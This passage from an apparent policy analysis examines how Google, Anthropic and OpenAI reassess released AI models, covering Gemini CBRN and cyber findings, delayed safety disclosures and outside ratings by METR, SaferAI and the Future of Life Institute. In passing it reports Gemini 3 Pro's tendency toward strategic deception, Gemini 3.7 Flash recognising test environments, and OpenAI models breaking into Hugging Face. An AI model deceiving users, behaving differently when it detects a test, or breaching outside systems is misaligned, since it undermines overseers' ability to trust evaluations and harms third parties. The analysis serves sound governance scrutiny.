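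The new result may well be right, since multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of danger and experts who tried to get weapons help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better evidence rather than a different threshold. The same doubt applies to Deep Think, because Google did not say which version of the CCL it used in the later analysis. Google kept its CBRN protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, which limited the effect of the lower finding.

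The November report also documents a decision not to reassess. Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, compared that version with the final one, and found no material change in capability. It then ran a few more tests and decided that the evidence did not justify repeating the whole evaluation. OpenAI's tests of o1 in 2024 had also used an earlier version of the model, but OpenAI published no comparable check.

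### A biology alert for a cheaper model

Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line of models, but it reached a CBRN alert that Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship released nine months earlier, had not. Google DeepMind placed it below the CCL because its average scores in the expert tests were modest and it needed explicit steering from experts to produce some details.

Google also ruled out the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN, the tier for significant but not severe harm. The alert and the TCL both come before the CCL, and Google's framework does not specify which a model should reach first, so the two findings are compatible. But the card's reasons for them are in tension. Google wrote that the model lacks the "actionable depth" to complete the most important scenarios when it explained the TCL finding, but it wrote in its explanation of the alert finding that some experts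 had obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage.

Google may have judged the TCL by what an ordinary attacker could achieve and the alert by what the best experts could extract. That would be a reasonable way to make an alert sensitive, but Google doesn't explain it in the card. The difference matters because a model at the TCL needs a residual risk assessment, which Google could then have revised if later evidence contradicted it.

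The previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google was still selling, might have given similar help to the experts whose results with 3.7 Flash triggered the alert. The two models scored close together on a benchmark of biology research tasks, with 76 percent for 3.6 Flash and 82 percent for 3.7 Flash. The model card doesn't report any test of whether the experts would have got similar help from 3.6 Flash.

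For other Flash models, Google has relied on assessments of larger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers them to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This saves work and is safe as long as the smaller model is weaker in the dangerous areas. The 3.7 Flash result is a reason to check that assumption each time.

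### When the public learned of the assessments

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published no safety results with it. Google had promised in Seoul the previous year to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had completed its testing before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune (2025). Google had still not published a model card a week later.

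The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of the dispute for an open letter, and UK parliamentarians took up the complaint that Google had broken its Seoul commitments. According to the timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini added on 3 April that the company considered the model an "experimental" release. Because the model was open to everyone, this was a weaker reason than it would have been for a trial with a few testers.

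Google eventually documented the March version, so the "experimental" label explains at most a delay in documentation. The card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, first called this version "Preview" and later "Experimental" to distinguish it from one released in May. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, records Google's conclusion that 2.5 Pro had not crossed the CCLs for autonomy, uplift or instrumental reasoning (working out how to pursue a goal, including by evading oversight).

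If Google's statement is accurate, the company made its determination on time but published it late. The delay still makes reassessment harder to trace. Suppose a company releases a model on day 0, learns on day 10 that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, and publishes its first assessment on day 30. Readers would see only one finding and could not tell that the company had revised it. They also could not use the original assessment to judge evidence that appeared in the first month. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two models for which Google first reported a cyber alert, so this information mattered to early users.

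Google has since published more at launch. According to its February 2026 progress report, it released the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro alongside the model. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google put its conclusions on the model card and promised the full report "shortly", so the original determination is at least on public record before outsiders begin to test it.

Google gave the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, and a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. Giving partners access before publishing the report is easier to defend than the order in 2025, because Google's framework lets the company give a few trusted testers early access without a full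 assessment.

The Argon report is more than 90 pages long and covers safeguards much more fully than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. It has separate sections on whether the safeguards cover dangerous cyber and CBRN requests and how well they resist attack, and it explains how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks. Outsiders can use these published results as a baseline for judging a jailbreak found later. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

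Four weeks after Argon's debut, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its "next frontier model", with stronger abilities at hacking-related and long-running tasks (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. Assessing Carbon for this release would not by itself have led Google to revisit its earlier decisions about Argon and the Gemini 3 models.

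### Evidence about models already in use

The clearest field evidence in Google's own reports comes from a laboratory trial. Panoplia Laboratories randomly assigned novices to work on a biological task either with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. The trial addressed a gap in the evidence, because answering questions about lab work is very different from doing it.

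Google DeepMind considered the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that its evidence as a whole did not show dangerous uplift. It did not apply the results to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the novices had used. The trial may have supported the earlier determination on 2.5 Pro. If so, Google could have documented a reassessment with little extra work by saying so.

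Before Gemini 3 Pro was released, outside testers reported that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare situations but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was poor at acting unnoticed and at understanding its own circumstances. The model passed one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

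This argument holds only while those abilities stay weak. By August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness and could recognize a test environment, though it could not get around the restrictions there. Google judged it to be below the relevant TCL, but did not revisit the deception finding in the card or say whether the newer model shares the tendency. Good behavior in tests is also less reassuring when a model can recognize that it is being tested.

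Jailbreaks and misuse are less prominent in these assessments. On the 3.7 Flash card, Google wrote that it was still working to improve resistance to jailbreaks and had recently strengthened its protections. The Decoder had reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, came with stronger safeguards against CBRN misuse and cyberattacks. Google did not say whether particular jailbreaks had prompted either change, or whether models already in use received the August update.

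Google's Threat Intelligence Group investigates how hackers use Gemini, and its findings could be directly relevant to the cyber CCL, which depends on how much a model helps attackers. For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google used threat intelligence to choose realistic attacks for its tests. It based its conclusion on those tests, expert review and outside testing, and cited no cases of earlier Gemini models being misused.

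Neither the Gemini 3 Pro report nor the 3.7 Flash card mentions an update to a safety case or a residual risk assessment. Google's framework did not require either document for these models, because neither had reached a CCL and 3.7 Flash had not reached a TCL. Deep Think may have been an exception while Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google says it applies mitigations in such cases, but the November report does not say whether Google also prepared a safety case for Deep Think.

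Google may have done more in private. It monitors released models through automated systems, human reviews, user feedback and partner reports, with the stated aim of improving its models and products and detecting misuse. Google does not publish the decisions of its Launch Review forum, and it has not said whether staff can bring a released model back to it. Any updated report that Google sent to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice would also be confidential.

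## How outside raters judge the reassessment provisions

Outside raters generally rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, but these rankings are a poor guide to the companies' reassessment provisions. The raters mostly grade other things, such as which risks a company tracks. The most detailed marks are for framework versions that Anthropic and Google have since replaced, and they measure what a company promised, regardless of whether it followed through.

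### METR's survey of common elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies without scoring them. METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, lists nine common elements, quotes the relevant passages for each and records which policies contain it. The December 2025 edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google's.

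Reassessment after release is not one of the nine elements in METR's survey. The closest is evaluation frequency, which METR finds in nine of the 12 policies, including those of all three companies. It finds accountability in all 12, but the commitments it groups under that heading are very different. For Anthropic, METR quotes the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer and the promise of a yearly outside review. For Google, it quotes a passage about sharing information with governments and other organizations, which names nobody inside the company. The survey is useful for finding clauses, but its lists don't show whether a clause obliges anyone to act.

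### SaferAI's marks, criterion by criterion

SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, grades the wording in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Discretionary wording such as "may consider" earns less than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

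SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards. The newer study draws only on the frameworks. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and a system card may describe something a company did once and has not promised to repeat.

Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33 and Google 20, against a median of 18. These are their marks on the criteria most relevant to reassessment:

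| Criterion | Share of overall score | Anthropic 2.2 (since replaced) | OpenAI 2 (apparently in force) | Google 3.0 (since replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats evaluations at set intervals | 1.25% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Allows for better techniques after training | 0.75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Monitors whether safeguards still work | 2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Updates its risk models when it finds new risks after release | 0.6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
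| Has escalation procedures for incidents | 1.6% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Names an owner for each risk | 1.6% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Has an executive risk officer | 0.8% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Has a committee that advises management on risk | 0.8% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Has a board committee that oversees risk | 2.5% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Involves external auditors | 2.5% | 75% | 50% | 10% |

The first five criteria concern what a company does after its initial evaluation and make up only about 6 percent of the overall score. Under the study's own weights, Anthropic averages 56 percent on these five, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 22 percent. The overall score, on which Anthropic and OpenAI nearly tie, therefore barely reflects the wide gap between them on reassessment.

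About two-thirds of that gap comes from Anthropic's full marks for evaluation frequency, which are out of date. Anthropic was the only company to set intervals in both time and computing power, but it dropped both when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It would probably still earn some credit for publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI's 0 percent is partly out of date too, because the company added a six-monthly check in a second document in May 2026.

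Stelling and colleagues give all three companies 50 percent for monitoring their safeguards, although the commitments differ a great deal. They credit Anthropic for having to specify in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were working, and Google for writing that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which allows it to do nothing. The criterion seems to reward companies more for describing monitoring than for committing to act on the results. The strength of the commitment still affects the score, since Google's mark fell when the company changed "will" to "may" in September 2025.

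The criterion on new risks comes closest to covering a trigger based on field evidence, and all three companies score 10 percent on it. Meta scores 75 percent, partly because it promises to design new tests when it identifies new threat scenarios. But a company could design those tests without reconsidering any model already in use. None of the 65 criteria covers whether a framework sets a deadline for reopening a determination.

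OpenAI does best on committees, with 90 percent each for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its board committee. The scores are for having these bodies, but OpenAI's framework names nobody to judge whether safeguards are failing. Anthropic gets 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the researchers could not tell whether the officer mainly makes decisions or challenges those of others.

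The study also shows that an old version of a framework can easily distort a rating. In their profile of Google, the researchers praise its "relatively large number of governance bodies" and name three councils. Elsewhere they note that version 3.0 removed those names, and they give Google 10 percent for its advisory committee.

### One OpenAI clause, two verdicts

METR and SaferAI disagree most clearly about OpenAI's clause on new and changed deployments, which can require new tests when, for example, the company lets customers fine-tune a model. METR quotes the clause as OpenAI's policy on the timing and frequency of evaluations, so it counts that element as present. SaferAI gives OpenAI 0 percent for evaluation frequency.

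METR and SaferAI read the same version, so the difference comes from their criteria. METR asks whether a policy sets out when evaluations take place. SaferAI asks whether the company repeats them regularly, at intervals of both time and computing power, and explains why it chose those intervals. SaferAI gives 0 percent to the policies of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which are three of the nine that METR lists under this element.

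The EU code of practice sets a third standard. For lighter evaluations, it accepts trigger points based on time or computing power, but also on stages of development, user access or the tools a model can use. OpenAI's rule on fine-tuning would fit that description, so a score of 0 percent seems harsh for a clause that can require new tests. But SaferAI's criterion exposes a gap that METR's list doesn't. If OpenAI doesn't change a model, the clause never requires another test, even if users learn to get more out of it.

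The studies also differ on whether Google has promised to stop development when its protections are inadequate. METR lists Google among the companies that have made this commitment, while SaferAI gives Google's policy on pausing a score of 10 percent. The passage METR quotes gives examples of when Google would consider a risk acceptable, so readers have to infer that Google would stop in other cases.

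### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives more weight to practice. Fortune (2025) reported that, for the previous edition, a panel of AI academics and governance experts examined public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies. The summer edition also uses public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its six categories cover risk assessment, harm that products already do, safety frameworks, plans for keeping far more powerful AI safe, company governance, and openness in sharing information.

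The 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The underlying scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, respectively (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. Such testing may make a first determination more reliable, but it doesn't oblige the company to revisit that determination. None of the index's six categories specifically covers reopening decisions.

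The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) addressed triggers more directly. Its reviewers wrote that the industry as a whole still lacked "clearly defined mitigation triggers" and saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. In the summer edition, the reviewers added that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios reported.

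The institute ranks Google above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments, whereas other raters also count safety research and model cards. Google uses more discretionary wording, and Meta is more specific about monitoring after release. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is only one point, so slightly different marks on a few criteria could reverse SaferAI's order.

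The summer grades also came out before some of the most relevant evidence. Axios reported them on 7 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed two weeks later that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and five weeks after the grades, Anthropic reported that its biology filters had not run on some traffic for eleven months. The institute could not have considered either incident in its grading unless the companies had told it privately.

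Companies can give their own account in the Future of Life Institute's survey. In its answers for the 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Anthropic referred to the "post deployment monitoring" section of its online transparency hub and said it expected to publish more soon. Such answers can direct reviewers to the right document, but reviewers still see only what the company chooses to disclose.

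### Expert readings of the 2026 texts

SaferAI did not score Anthropic's rewritten policy. Williams and Freund reviewed it, also without a score, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research group. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied the text. They valued the Risk Reports because Anthropic would have to explain its decisions to proceed and cover some internal models, which no other frontier company did in a structured way.

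Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, in effect "grading its own homework". Anthropic had argued that no well-established organizations existed to carry out broader outside reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request such a review.

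thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much harsher about the same text. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he wrote, and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about model releases remained.

The two readings differ mainly in how much they valued the old promise. Williams and Freund were less concerned than others about losing it, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because an escape clause about competitors' safeguards had always made the commitment conditional. They also saw more to gain from regular reports. The reports improve disclosure about reassessment, but, as thezvi objects, Anthropic still decides whether new evidence has undermined its earlier argument.

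The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praised Google for explaining more clearly when and how it reassesses new versions of a model. It did not discuss the second condition that Google had added before a full assessment becomes necessary, which could lead to fewer assessments even though the procedure is clearer. The new governance section is thin and would do little to improve Google's low marks on decision-makers.

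The commentary also welcomed Google's choice not to write a separate framework for legal compliance. A single framework is easier for raters to assess. SaferAI had to choose between two Anthropic documents and scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's broadest reassessment trigger is in its newer Frontier Governance Framework, so anyone who grades only the Preparedness Framework will miss it.

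### What the marks leave out

A framework can score well for a promise that the company cannot keep. SaferAI would have scored Anthropic's incident procedures higher if the company had kept the more detailed 2023 version, which included a numerical safety buffer. But Anthropic had admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its testing techniques.

SaferAI's study scores only the frameworks, so it can also miss useful commitments made elsewhere. It gives no company more than 10 percent for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. In a separate report in May 2025, Anthropic had estimated how often a universal jailbreak would be publicly available. That estimate is a better baseline for judging new jailbreaks than anything in Anthropic's policy, but the study's rules exclude it.

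Outside studies are an important source of field evidence, yet SaferAI gives all 12 companies 0 percent on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. SaferAI's marks do not take into account the EU code, which limits how long its signatories can delay publication.

Some raters have ties to the companies they study. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI disclosed its help beside the score. It also publishes the quotations and reasoning behind its marks, which makes any bias easier to detect. METR discloses that several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given it free access to models.

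Neither METR's survey nor SaferAI's study checks whether a company complied with a reassessment trigger, and the headline findings of the Future of Life Institute's index include no such check. To check compliance, a reviewer would need to find out when the company received the evidence, who assessed it and what they decided. METR has come closer in its work inside Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise tested the safeguards, not whether Anthropic then reopened a determination.

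The outside review in Anthropic's policy is better suited to the task. In the version that METR quotes, Anthropic promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It also promised more frequent internal reviews, and noted that nobody had done an outside review of this kind before. A reviewer could verify that a Risk Report came out on time, or that Anthropic published an analysis within 30 days when its policy required one. But the review covers only procedure, so it would not settle whether Anthropic was right to decide that a model's risks did not "significantly exceed" earlier ones.

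Williams and Freund confirm that version 3.0 kept this review, but they cite no findings from any completed review. SaferAI's 75 percent score for external audit reflects only the promise of one. These assessments therefore do not indicate what the reviewers have found or whether they have completed a first review.
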